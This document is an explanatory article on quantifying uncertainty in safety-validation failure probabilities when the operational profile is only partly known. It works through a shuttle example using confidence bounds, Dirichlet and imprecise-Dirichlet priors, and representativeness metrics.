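# Measuring uncertainty in safety-validation results when real operating conditions are not fully known

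## Why a test result depends on conditions nobody has fully observed

Safety validation means checking that a system operates safely in the environment where people will use it. Engineers do it for automated vehicles, for the protection systems that shut down nuclear reactors, and increasingly for software built on language models. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into three tasks: finding a disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. That probability matters most when someone must decide whether the system may enter service.

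The failure probability is the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen use, demand or mile. A random trip is usually dry in a desert city but often wet in a rainy one, so the same vehicle can have a different failure probability in each. To calculate either, an analyst needs a model of how often each condition arises. Such a model comes from expert knowledge or from data, as Corso and colleagues note, and the experts may be wrong and the data sparse. Testers can't know how many of next year's trips will be rainy, even if they know exactly how many of their tests were.

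Software engineers call the missing quantity the operational profile. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes it as a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used. For a system that meets a limited number of distinct operating conditions, the profile is the true share of each condition in real use.

### The failure probability as a weighted sum

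Suppose that real use divides into K operating conditions, which do not overlap and together cover everything. Write pᵢ for the share of real use that falls in condition i, and θᵢ for the probability that the system fails on a use in that condition. The law of total probability then gives the overall failure probability θ:

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K

The overall probability of failure is found by multiplying the failure probability in each condition by that condition's share of real use, then adding the results. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum for automated vehicles, where each condition is a family of driving scenarios. The same sum appears in work on reactor protection and on language-model agents.

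*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much the weights can matter, using a hypothetical image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester picks 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and with those weights the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers judged each individual result correctly, but their test sets did not match the real proportions of cats and dogs.

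According to the formula, moving a share δ of use from condition i to condition j changes the failure probability by δ(θⱼ − θᵢ). Wiesbrock's first tester had about 33 percentage points too few dogs, and dogs are 10 points harder than cats, so the result came out 3.3 points too high. A wrong mix of conditions therefore causes no error when the system performs equally well in all of them, and the most error when one is much more dangerous than the rest, which is the situation that safety engineers worry about.

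A failure probability therefore depends on both the system and how it is used. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of two people who run the same program. One often enters inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does, so the first is more likely to see a failure. Zhao also calculates that removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 per year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

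Test data on language models show the same dependence. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had models read official hazard statements for chemicals from saved web pages. One model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, failed in none of 18 runs on substances with a single hazard statement and in 7 of 69 runs on substances with several. The researchers assumed a weighting of 20% single and 80% several, which gives a failure probability of about 8%. Reversing the weights gives about 2%. The researchers had no usage log from which to estimate the weights, so they stated them as assumptions. They warn that an analyst who has a log but ignores its limits will report more precision than the evidence supports.

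### Conditions in the design, conditions on the road, and their frequencies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), distinguishes between two sets of conditions. The operational design domain specifies the operating conditions in which a developer designed the system to drive safely. The target operational domain describes the real-world conditions that the system may meet where it is deployed.

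Either the design domain or the target domain can be broader. A vehicle designed for snow may go into service in a city where it never snows. More often, according to ISO, the target domain contains conditions that the design domain lacks, because no written specification covers everything that happens on a road. In that case the vehicle needs a way to detect when it has left its design domain, and a fallback manoeuvre to perform.

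Waymo suspended its driverless taxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Several of its cars had been unable to get through flooded streets and had caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Flooded streets are a rare condition, but they belong to that city's target domain whether or not a developer's specification includes them. A developer who lists them still has to know how often a car meets one, whether on one trip in a thousand or one in a million, to calculate the weighted sum.

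The two domains list the conditions that the vehicle is designed for and the conditions that it will meet, but neither includes how often each condition occurs. An operational profile adds those frequencies to the conditions that the vehicle will meet. Zhao and colleagues describe the design domain as an operational profile without the probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares tests with real use only where the two domains overlap. This restriction is sensible, but another part of the safety argument then has to cover trips outside the design domain.

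A scenario suite is the set of test scenarios that a developer uses to validate a system, and the test mix is the share of each operating condition among the tests that the developer ran. Anyone with the test files can count the test mix. The operational profile describes a population of future trips, so an analyst has to infer it, usually from an operational log, which is a limited sample of real use. Representativeness is how closely the test mix matches the operational profile, so any measurement of it compares a known quantity with an estimated one.

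Developers often make test conditions differ from operating conditions on purpose. Tests meant to find faults should concentrate on hard cases, because a suite that copied ordinary traffic would consist mostly of uneventful driving. To imitate this practice in a synthetic suite of 1,600 scenarios, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues multiplied the weight of adverse weather by 1.4 and that of night driving by 1.25. Zhao calls such work debug testing and contrasts it with acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system would fail in service. One set of tests can serve both purposes if the analyst afterwards gives less weight to the conditions that the suite overrepresents. But this correction requires the operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs in service and is not fully known.

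Testing on public roads partly avoids the need to know in advance how often each condition occurs, because the miles driven include conditions in their natural proportions. But according to Zhao and colleagues, demonstrating a very low accident rate this way takes millions or billions of miles. They also point out that the mix of conditions changes as new roads open and roadworks come and go.

Scenarios also vary within each condition. "Wet night" covers both drizzle on an empty road and a downpour at a busy junction, and θᵢ is an average over all such scenarios in the proportions in which they occur in real use. The same researchers observe that testers normally generate scenarios within a condition by a more efficient method, such as an optimization algorithm that searches for failures. A suite can therefore have the right number of wet nights but a different mix of them from the one that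 occurs in real use.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Even when the operating conditions are well defined, an analyst can be unsure of the system's safety in use for three reasons. There may be too few tests to estimate precisely how often the system fails in each condition (θᵢ). The operational log may be too short to estimate precisely how often each condition occurs (pᵢ). And even an analyst who knew both exactly could not predict how many failures will occur next month, because that depends on chance.

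Reliability engineers classify these uncertainties as epistemic, which come from lack of knowledge, or aleatory, which come from chance. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The uncertainty left by having few tests or a short log is epistemic, while chance variation in next month's trips is aleatory.

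Aleatory uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) mix easily, because engineers estimate the probabilities they use to describe chance. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building, where gusts are random but their statistics come from a finite record. They also calculate how likely a structure is to fail if its strength averages 50 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and its load averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the probability of failure is 0.0027. This result is only as reliable as the averages and standard deviations used to calculate it. If the true standard deviation of the strength were 12, the same formula would give about 0.009, more than three times as much. In a test of an automated vehicle, the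 operational profile is likewise based on a finite record of operating conditions.

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is informative about the unknown quantity. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple case in which a hidden coin decides the answer to one question and has no effect on any other. A learner could see a million answers to the other questions and learn nothing about the coin, but one answer to the question it decides would reveal it. Vehicle testing has a similar limit. Another ten thousand test drives would narrow the estimates of how often the vehicle fails in each condition, but not of how often each condition occurs, because the developer chose how many tests to run in each. Estimating how often conditions occur requires observations of real use, such as trip logs or weather records.

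Even when everything else is known, results still vary by chance. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that a system in service meets only a finite number of cases, so the harm it actually does can exceed the expected harm. Suppose a vehicle has a failure probability of exactly 0.0025 per trip and makes 1,000 independent trips. The expected number of failures is 2.5, but there is about an 8% chance of none and about an 11% chance of five or more, which is at least double what an operator planning for the average would expect. No amount of testing would narrow that range, although changing the vehicle or its use would move it.

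### The standard bound after failure-free tests

The usual calculation for a clean test record deals with the shortage of tests, and with nothing else. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, set it out for reactor protection systems. Suppose that N independent tests produce no failure. If the true failure probability is q, the chance of such a record is (1 − q)^N. A large q makes a clean record improbable, so the analyst chooses a small number α and rejects every q for which that chance would fall below α. The largest value that survives satisfies

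(1 − q)^N = α

Because 1 − q is never greater than e^(−q), every surviving value also satisfies e^(−qN) ≥ α. Taking logarithms gives the standard bound:

q ≤ ln(1/α)/N

With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests. This is a 95% confidence bound, meaning that the procedure gives a limit at or above the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being safe.

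Engineers used this method to support a claim that the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. They tested the system on 5,000 simulated demands. For 5,000 tests without a failure, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.00092 on the probability of failure per demand at 99% confidence, where ln(1/α) is 4.6. This is just below the claimed limit of 0.001.

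Operating conditions appear nowhere in the formula, and it is worth seeing where they went. Let nᵢ be the number of tests in condition i. The chance of a clean record is now the product of the terms (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ, and the reasoning above, followed by division by N, leads to

(n₁/N)θ₁ + (n₂/N)θ₂ + … + (n_K/N)θ_K ≤ ln(1/α)/N

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the familiar form, but its weights are the test shares nᵢ/N. A test record with no failures therefore limits the failure probability for future use with the same mix of conditions as the tests. This probability equals the failure probability in service if nᵢ/N = pᵢ for every condition. If the shares differ, the true limit can be considerably higher.

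Bishop and Povyakalo report that the first assumption in IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, is that the test data have the same distribution as the demands in operation. The standard also assumes that the tests are independent, that the testers can detect any failure, that there are more than 100 tests and that none of them fails. An engineer can arrange or check most of these assumptions in the laboratory. The match with real demands is harder to check because those demands occur outside the laboratory and mostly in the future.

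### A shuttle with four operating conditions

In an invented example, an autonomous shuttle runs on a fixed route, and its developer distinguishes four operating conditions: dry day, dry night, wet day and wet night. The operational log holds 200 independent trips. The developer builds 2,000 test scenarios, with each condition in the same proportion as in the log, and the shuttle passes every test.

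| Operating condition | Trips in the log | Share of the log | Tests in the suite | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 120 | 60% | 1,200 | 0 |
| Dry night | 50 | 25% | 500 | 0 |
| Wet day | 26 | 13% | 260 | 0 |
| Wet night | 4 | 2% | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 100% | 2,000 | 0 |

The target is a failure probability of at most 0.0025, or one failed trip in 400. After 2,000 tests without a failure, the standard upper bound at 95% confidence is ln(20)/2,000, or about 0.0015. About 1,200 such tests would have met the target, so the developer seems to have a comfortable margin.

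The test mix also looks right, because the total variation distance between the suite and the log (half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares) is zero. The shuttle therefore appears to pass on both counts, but this result depends partly on four wet-night trips.

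## Describing uncertainty about the operational profile

Four of the 200 trips in the shuttle's log (2%) took place on wet nights. The share among all future trips could easily be 1% or 4%, and the developer needs to express that uncertainty in a form that later calculations can use. An analyst can do this in three common ways: start from one prior belief about the profile and update it with the log, repeat the update for a set of prior beliefs, or calculate confidence limits from the log without any prior belief. All three methods treat the trips as independent draws from the same operational profile, but they produce very different intervals for the wet-night share, mainly because the intervals measure different things.

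### Updating one prior belief

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst uses a probability distribution, called the prior, to describe what they believe before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data to produce an updated distribution, called the posterior. The usual prior for a set of shares that sum to one is a Dirichlet distribution. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) use one in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* to describe how often users of a web service send each type of request.

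The analyst chooses a prior mean yᵢ for each condition, which is its expected share, and a prior strength n₀, which is the number of observations that the prior belief counts for. If condition i then occurs kᵢ times in n logged trips, the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with strength n₀ + n and mean

(n₀yᵢ + kᵢ)/(n₀ + n)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding n₀ imaginary trips to the log. Suppose the shuttle's developer adds one imaginary trip in each of the four conditions, so every prior mean is 0.25 and the strength is 4. The posterior mean for wet nights is (1 + 4)/(4 + 200), or 0.0245. The 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability under this one prior, runs from about 0.008 to 0.050.

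Priors can also come from experience. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, give the example of a fruit-picking robot whose operators know that about 80% of 200 earlier missions succeeded. Gerasimou and Zhao turn this into a prior with mean 0.8 and strength 200. They also warn that an inaccurate prior leads to incorrect verification results. In the shuttle example, if 10% of trips on a neighbouring route took place on wet nights, a prior with mean 0.1 and strength 20 raises the shuttle's estimate to 0.027. With a strength of 200, the estimate is 0.060, three times the share in the log. The developer has to decide how many trips on the neighbouring route should count as one shuttle trip, because the log doesn't contain the information needed to work this out.

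Choosing a prior is also hard when there is no experience to draw on. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest giving every condition the same prior mean, which they say expresses complete ignorance. Walter (2013), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict*, argues that equal probabilities express indifference between the possibilities, which is a definite belief. Someone who knows nothing about a route has no reason to expect that a quarter of its trips will be on wet nights.

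The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use 32 conditions in their example, combining two kinds each of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. Eight of the 32 are wet nights. If the shuttle's developer used the same division and again added one imaginary trip per condition, the same four trips would give an estimated share of wet nights of (8 + 4)/(32 + 200), or 0.052, which is more than twice the earlier estimate.

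### Walley's model: every prior mean at once

Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model in 1996 for analysts who have no prior information. The model uses a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the analyst treats as equally admissible beliefs. The priors all have the same small strength, s, but their means take every possible value. For example, the expected share of trips made on wet nights ranges from almost none to almost all.

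The analyst updates each prior separately and reports the lowest and highest results. Setting the prior mean close to 0 and then close to 1 in the formula above gives the limits for the posterior mean:

kᵢ/(n + s) and (kᵢ + s)/(n + s)

*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) explains the model with Walley's example of a bag of marbles in unknown colours. Before the first draw, the probability of drawing red could be anything from 0 to 1. If one of the first six marbles drawn is red, the probability that the next is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8 when s is 2.

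For the shuttle's wet nights, the same s gives limits of 4/202 and 6/202, or about 0.020 and 0.030. Dividing wet nights into eight kinds would not change these limits, because the formula uses only the total number of wet nights, the length of the log and s. The limits are also reasonable for a condition missing from the log. If it never snowed during the 200 trips, the estimated share of snowy trips lies between 0 and 0.0099, whereas a single prior with a strength close to zero would lead the analyst to conclude that it never snows on this route.

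This range is a prior-sensitivity interval, which shows how much an estimate changes as the prior varies over a credal set. It is computed only from the posterior mean under each prior, so it leaves out the uncertainty around each mean that remains because the log is only a sample.

### Bounding both the mean and the strength

A developer often knows something about a route before the shuttle runs on it. For instance, weather records might suggest that between 5% and 10% of trips will be on wet nights. The simplest way to use this knowledge is to keep the prior's strength fixed, as Walley's model does, and allow only prior means within that range. But the width of the resulting interval would then depend only on the length of the log, even if the log contradicted the weather records.

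Statisticians call such a contradiction prior-data conflict. When it occurs, either the prior belief or the data is wrong in some way, and the analyst should be less sure of the result. A single Dirichlet prior hides the conflict. Suppose an analyst expects a condition to occur on 15% of trips, with a prior strength of 20, and then sees it on 10 of 20 trips. The posterior mean is (3 + 10)/40, or 0.325. A colleague who expected 30%, with the same prior strength, and saw the condition on 7 of 20 trips would have a posterior mean of (6 + 7)/40, which is also 0.325. The full posterior distributions are identical too, although the data roughly confirmed the colleague's belief and contradicted the analyst's. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) makes the same comparison for component reliability and finds that a single prior gives "a false sense of certainty"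 when it conflicts with the data.

*Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* (Walter and Augustin, 2009) solves this by letting the prior strength vary as well as the prior mean. Suppose the mean can be anything from 0.1 to 0.2 and the strength anything from 5 to 20, and the analyst then observes 20 trips.

| Trips with the condition | Lowest posterior mean | Highest posterior mean | Width |
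|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | (20 × 0.1 + 3)/40 = 0.125 | (20 × 0.2 + 3)/40 = 0.175 | 0.05 |
| 10 of 20 | (20 × 0.1 + 10)/40 = 0.30 | (5 × 0.2 + 10)/25 = 0.44 | 0.14 |

Three trips in 20 is a share of 0.15, in the middle of the prior range, and the interval is narrow. Ten trips in 20 would be very surprising under these prior beliefs, because even if the true share were 0.2, ten or more would occur in only about 0.3% of such samples. With ten trips, the interval is almost three times as wide, because its upper limit comes from the weakest prior in the set, which the data shift most, while its lower limit still comes from a strong one. If the strength had been fixed at 20, the limits would have been 0.30 and 0.35, and the interval would have been no wider than with three trips.

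Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, give the general formula for the width. If the prior means range from y₁ to y₂ and the strengths from a to b, and d is the distance from the observed share to the nearest prior mean, then

width = b(y₂ − y₁)/(b + n) + d·n(b − a)/((a + n)(b + n))

The first term is the width the interval would have if every prior had the maximum strength, b. The second is the extra width caused by conflict. It is zero when the observed share lies within the prior range (d = 0) or when the strength is fixed (a = b). For ten trips in 20, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.09.

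These priors matter much less with the shuttle's 200 trips. If the weather records suggest a wet-night share of 0.05 to 0.10 and the developer again allows a prior strength of 5 to 20, the posterior mean lies between about 0.021 and 0.027. The share in the log differs from the share in the records, but this adds only 0.002 to the width of this range because even the strongest prior has a tenth of the log's weight.

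### Confidence limits from the log alone

Confidence limits, like the standard bound after failure-free tests, need no prior. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published a procedure for calculating them for a single share. For the shuttle, which logged four wet nights in 200 trips, the limits are about 0.005 and 0.050. If the true share were at the upper limit, a log of 200 trips would have only a 2.5% chance of containing four or fewer wet nights. If it were at the lower limit, the chance of four or more would be 2.5%.

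These limits apply to one condition at a time. If a developer calculates them for all four conditions, any of the intervals could miss its true value, so all four may contain their true values in fewer than 95% of repeated samples. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error equally among the conditions and calculate each interval at 98.75% confidence. The wet-night interval then widens to about 0.004 to 0.060.

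Instead of setting limits for each condition, an analyst can limit how far the whole profile differs from the log. Weissman and colleagues proved a widely used bound of this type in 2003. It limits the total variation distance between the two, the same measure that showed no difference between the shuttle's test suite and its log. In its simplest form, the bound follows in three steps:

1. Take any group of conditions, such as "all wet trips". According to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the group's share of the log exceeds its true share by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).
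2. The total variation distance between the log and the profile equals the largest such excess for any group of conditions.
3. With K conditions, there are 2^K − 2 groups that contain some of the conditions but not all. The chance that at least one of them has an excess of t or more is therefore at most (2^K − 2)e^(−2nt²).

Four conditions form 14 such groups. Setting 14e^(−400t²) equal to 0.05 gives t ≈ 0.119, so the developer can be 95% confident that the total variation distance between the profile and the log is at most 0.119.

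This is a weak bound for wet nights, because on its own it allows their share to be anything from 0 to 0.139. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for a share near one half, which varies much more from sample to sample than a share near 2%. The bound also grows with the number of conditions, and is about 0.25 for a log of 200 trips divided into 32 conditions. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) later derived tighter inequalities, with the largest improvement when there are many categories. However, a bound on the total covers every group of conditions at once, so an analyst can use it without deciding beforehand which conditions matter.

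### What each interval measures

The table below collects the results for the shuttle's wet nights. It includes one new row, which gives the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound of the 95% credible intervals across all priors in Walley's set.

| Method | Wet-night share | What the interval includes |
|---|---|---|
| One prior (mean 0.25, strength 4), 95% credible interval | 0.008 to 0.050 | Sampling error |
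| Walley's model, s = 2, range of posterior means | 0.020 to 0.030 | Choice of prior |
| Prior mean 0.05 to 0.10, strength 5 to 20, range of posterior means | 0.021 to 0.027 | Choice of prior |
| Walley's model, s = 2, all 95% credible intervals combined | 0.005 to 0.057 | Sampling error and choice of prior |
| Clopper-Pearson, 95% confidence | 0.005 to 0.050 | Sampling error |
| Weissman bound, 95% confidence | 0 to 0.139 | Sampling error, for all groups of conditions at once |

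The range of posterior means in Walley's model covers only part of the uncertainty. It is less than a quarter as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval, and it excludes the possibility that wet nights make up 4% of trips. If they did, about one log in ten would still contain four or fewer wet-night trips.

The mistake is easy to make because the terms are not standard. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate the posterior mean at prior strengths of 5 and 20, and say that the two results define "credible bounds" on the profile. A credible interval usually means a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 95%. The range between two posterior means contains no particular share, and when the log is short it can leave out most of the plausible values.

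The difference grows as the log gets longer. In Walley's model, the width of the range is s/(n + s), so ten times as many trips make it about ten times narrower, whereas sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trips. If the shuttle's log held 40 wet nights in 2,000 trips, the posterior means would range from 0.020 to 0.021, while the Clopper-Pearson limits would be about 0.014 and 0.027. With a log that long, the choice between reasonable weak priors hardly matters, but the upper confidence limit for the wet-night share is still almost twice the lower one.

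Credible and confidence intervals both include sampling error and are almost the same for the shuttle, but they support different statements. Under the prior with strength 4, the developer can say that the wet-night share has a 95% probability of lying between 0.008 and 0.050. The Clopper-Pearson limits don't support such a statement about this particular log, but the procedure's 95% success rate doesn't depend on a prior being right.

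Bernard reports a 1964 result by Thatcher on predicting how often something will happen in future observations. Thatcher found that no single prior always gives Bayesian limits that match both the lower and the upper confidence limit. Each limit needs its own prior, and the two priors are the extremes of Walley's set when s is 1. The same is true of the wet-night share, where combining the 95% credible intervals under all the priors in that set gives exactly the Clopper-Pearson interval.

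### Arguments for and against sets of priors

The main argument for using a set of priors is that few people can defend a single exact one. Walter points out that the theoretical case for Bayesian methods assumes people can make arbitrarily fine distinctions between their beliefs, which nobody can do in practice. A developer may be able to defend "between 5% and 10% of trips" from weather records, but hardly "7.3%". A more exact prior is unnecessary if the whole range leads to the same decision. If it doesn't, choosing one value would hide that the decision depends on a guess. Conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates worst-case failure probabilities from a few partial statements of belief, relies on the same idea.

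Bernard adds that a single prior can give the same prediction in two very different states of knowledge. With two categories and a symmetric prior, the probability that the next observation falls in the first category is one half before any data, and still one half after 100 observations in each category. In Walley's model with s = 2, this probability ranges from 0 to 1 before any data and from 0.495 to 0.505 after those observations. The argument is stronger against the common practice of reporting only a mean than against reporting a full posterior distribution, which also narrows as data arrive.

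One could instead assign probabilities to the priors in the set, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Walter replies that averaging the priors with these weights produces another single prior, with the false precision that the set was supposed to avoid.

Critics object that the choice of s is arbitrary. The choice matters most for rare conditions, because the upper limit is (k + s)/(n + s) and k is small. For the shuttle's wet nights, the upper limit rises from 0.025 when s is 1 to 0.030 when s is 2 and 0.067 when s is 10, while the lower limit hardly changes. Bernard describes s as the number of observations needed to halve the initial width of the interval. A value near zero makes the analyst overconfident after a few observations, and a very large value prevents any learning.

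The best argument for setting s to at least 1 is its connection with confidence limits. Bernard considers a sequence of ten trials with eight successes and tests whether the chance of success is above one half. The standard p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the chance were no higher than that, ranges from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on whether the experimenter planned to stop after ten trials, eight successes or two failures, and on how the test counts results exactly as extreme as the one observed. In Walley's model with s = 1, the probability that the chance of success is one half or less has exactly the same range. The interval covers all of these conventions, so the analyst doesn't need to know which stopping rule the experimenter used. This justifies a minimum value for s, but the choice between 1 and 2 remains a convention.

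Walley's intervals do not depend on how the analyst divides the conditions, but even this feature is controversial. In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin developed an alternative that also produces lower and upper probabilities but does not assume how many categories exist. It could suit a road environment where nobody can list every condition in advance.

Some complain that the intervals are too narrow, which is true if someone treats a range of posterior means as a complete statement of uncertainty. Combining the credible intervals corrects this. Others complain that the intervals are too wide. When they are too wide to be useful, Walter says the analyst should add only assumptions that they can justify. For the shuttle, the developer could use weather records to limit the prior mean, but would then have to defend those limits. The bounds on prior strength also need to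 be justified. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use 5 to 20 in their numerical example to represent uncertain confidence in the prior, but they don't derive these values from data.

The analyst must also choose the shape of the set. Walter and Augustin combine every mean in the range with every strength, which widens the interval when prior and data conflict but gives no extra precision when they agree especially well. Walter and Coolen designed a boat-shaped set that widens the interval under conflict and also gives extra precision under strong agreement. Walter concedes that the arguments for allowing a wider range of means at high strength are as convincing as those for allowing a wider range at low strength, so the theory alone doesn't determine the shape.

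Sets of priors also take more work. The analyst has to ask experts for two limits instead of one number, although Walter argues that experts often find a range easier to give. The calculations are simple for posterior means, whose extremes occur at the limits of the set, but can be difficult for other quantities, such as variances.

A more fundamental objection applies when these intervals are used to make decisions. With a single prior, choosing the best response to every possible log in advance leads to the same decision as waiting for the log and then choosing the best action. Augustin's *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* shows that this equivalence can fail for sets of priors, because updating each prior separately and then choosing an action can produce a worse decision rule than planning in advance. The intervals can still be used to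 describe what a log reveals about the profile, but a developer who will use them to decide whether the shuttle may enter service has a reason to fix the decision rule before collecting the log.

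## How representative the tests are, as an interval

The shuttle's test mix matches its operational log exactly, so the distance between the two is zero. But the developer needs the distance from the test mix to the operational profile, and the log is only a sample of that profile. The answer should therefore be an interval wide enough to reflect how little can be learned about real use from 200 trips. Most published measures of representativeness give a single number. A method from November 2025 gives an interval, but its published example shows that the interval can be far too narrow.

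### Two measures of distance

If wᵢ is the share of condition i in the test mix and pᵢ is its share in the operational profile, the total variation distance between the two is

D_TV = ½(|w₁ − p₁| + |w₂ − p₂| + … + |w_K − p_K|)

Halving the sum avoids counting each mismatch twice, as an excess in one condition and a shortage in another. The distance is the fraction of the tests that a developer would have to move to other conditions to match real use. It is also the largest difference, for any group of conditions, between the group's share of the tests and its share of real use. *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) starts from this second definition. Suppose the shuttle's true profile is 56% dry days, 25% dry nights, 14% wet days and 5% wet nights. The test mix is ½(0.04 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.03), or 0.04, away from it. Wet trips make up 19% of real use but 15% of the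 tests, a difference of four percentage points, and no group of conditions has a larger one.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is built from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

KL(p‖m) = p₁ ln(p₁/m₁) + … + p_K ln(p_K/m_K)

KL divergence is infinite if p contains a condition that m lacks. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, m = (w + p)/2, which lacks nothing that either of them contains:

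D_JS = ½KL(w‖m) + ½KL(p‖m)

With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, or about 0.69, for distributions with nothing in common.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is more sensitive than total variation distance to the loss of a rare condition, because it depends on relative changes. If the shuttle's route had no wet nights and 2% more dry days than the test mix, the total variation distance would be 0.02 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence 0.0070. If the wet nights stayed and 2% of trips moved from dry days to dry nights, the total variation distance would still be 0.02, but the divergence would be 0.00028, 25 times smaller. The divergence is also harder to interpret, because for small differences it shrinks with the square of the mismatch. A value of 0.00028 looks like perfect agreement, even though one test in 50 is in the wrong condition.

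### Measures that give a single number

*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) compares generated driving scenarios with recorded ones using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This distance suits continuous quantities such as speed because an analyst can calculate it directly from two samples, and because it counts a shift from 50 to 51 km/h as smaller than a shift from 50 to 90 km/h. Total variation distance treats any two different conditions as equally far apart.

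De Gelder and colleagues also criticize an earlier comparison by Feng and colleagues for checking vehicle speeds and the gaps between vehicles separately. Two sets of scenarios can match on each measure but pair speeds with gaps differently. In the shuttle's log, for example, 15% of trips are wet and 27% are at night. A developer who chose weather and time of day independently at those rates would run 4% of the tests on wet nights, twice the share in the log. The tests would match the log on each factor, but the overall mix would be 0.04 away from it.

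Separate checks are still used. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, assessed simulation data for neural networks that help aircraft avoid each other. They compared the distribution of each input, such as the relative altitude of the two aircraft, with a target distribution. A chi-squared test, which checks whether chance alone could explain a difference, was unsuitable because trivial differences are statistically significant in a data set of 1.97 million rows. It rejected even an input whose distribution almost exactly matched the target. They therefore used KL divergence and Cramér's V, a version of the chi-squared statistic that removes the effect of sample size, and graded each result from "Excellent" to "Fail".

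The grades depend heavily on which measure is used and how empty intervals are handled. Relative altitude gets "Fail" for its KL divergence of 1.04 but "Good" for its V of 0.17. The calculation assigns each empty interval a share of one in a million to keep the KL divergence finite. An empty interval that should hold 1% of the data then adds 0.09 to the divergence, almost twice the upper limit for "Excellent". With a share of one in a billion, it would add 0.16.

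Some of the published values of V also look too small for the paper's formula. When two distributions are similar, V² should be about twice the KL divergence. The KL divergence for the distance between the aircraft is 0.024, which implies a V of about 0.22 and a grade of "Moderate", but the paper reports a V of 0.021 and a grade of "Excellent".

A larger difficulty is that Stefani and colleagues chose their target distributions from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They were open about this; their aim was to demonstrate the procedure, and suitable operational data can take a long time to collect. But a "Fail" could then mean either that the test data are unrepresentative or that the assumed target is wrong, and the grade doesn't show which.

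### An interval from a set of priors

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that earlier measures treat a sample of real-world data as if it were real use itself. Their method treats the profile as unknown and has five steps:

1. Choose the operating factors, divide each into levels, and treat every combination of levels as one condition.
2. Count the share of each condition in the scenario suite.
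3. Count how often each condition occurs in a sample of real use, and choose a prior mean for each condition and a range for the prior strength.
4. Update the Dirichlet prior at the lowest and the highest strength, and take the posterior mean of every share.
5. Calculate the distance between the test mix and each of the two posterior means, and report the two results as an interval.

This is a prior-sensitivity interval for a distance. The researchers say it shows how much the assessment depends on prior beliefs, and that a wide interval suggests a need for more operational data.

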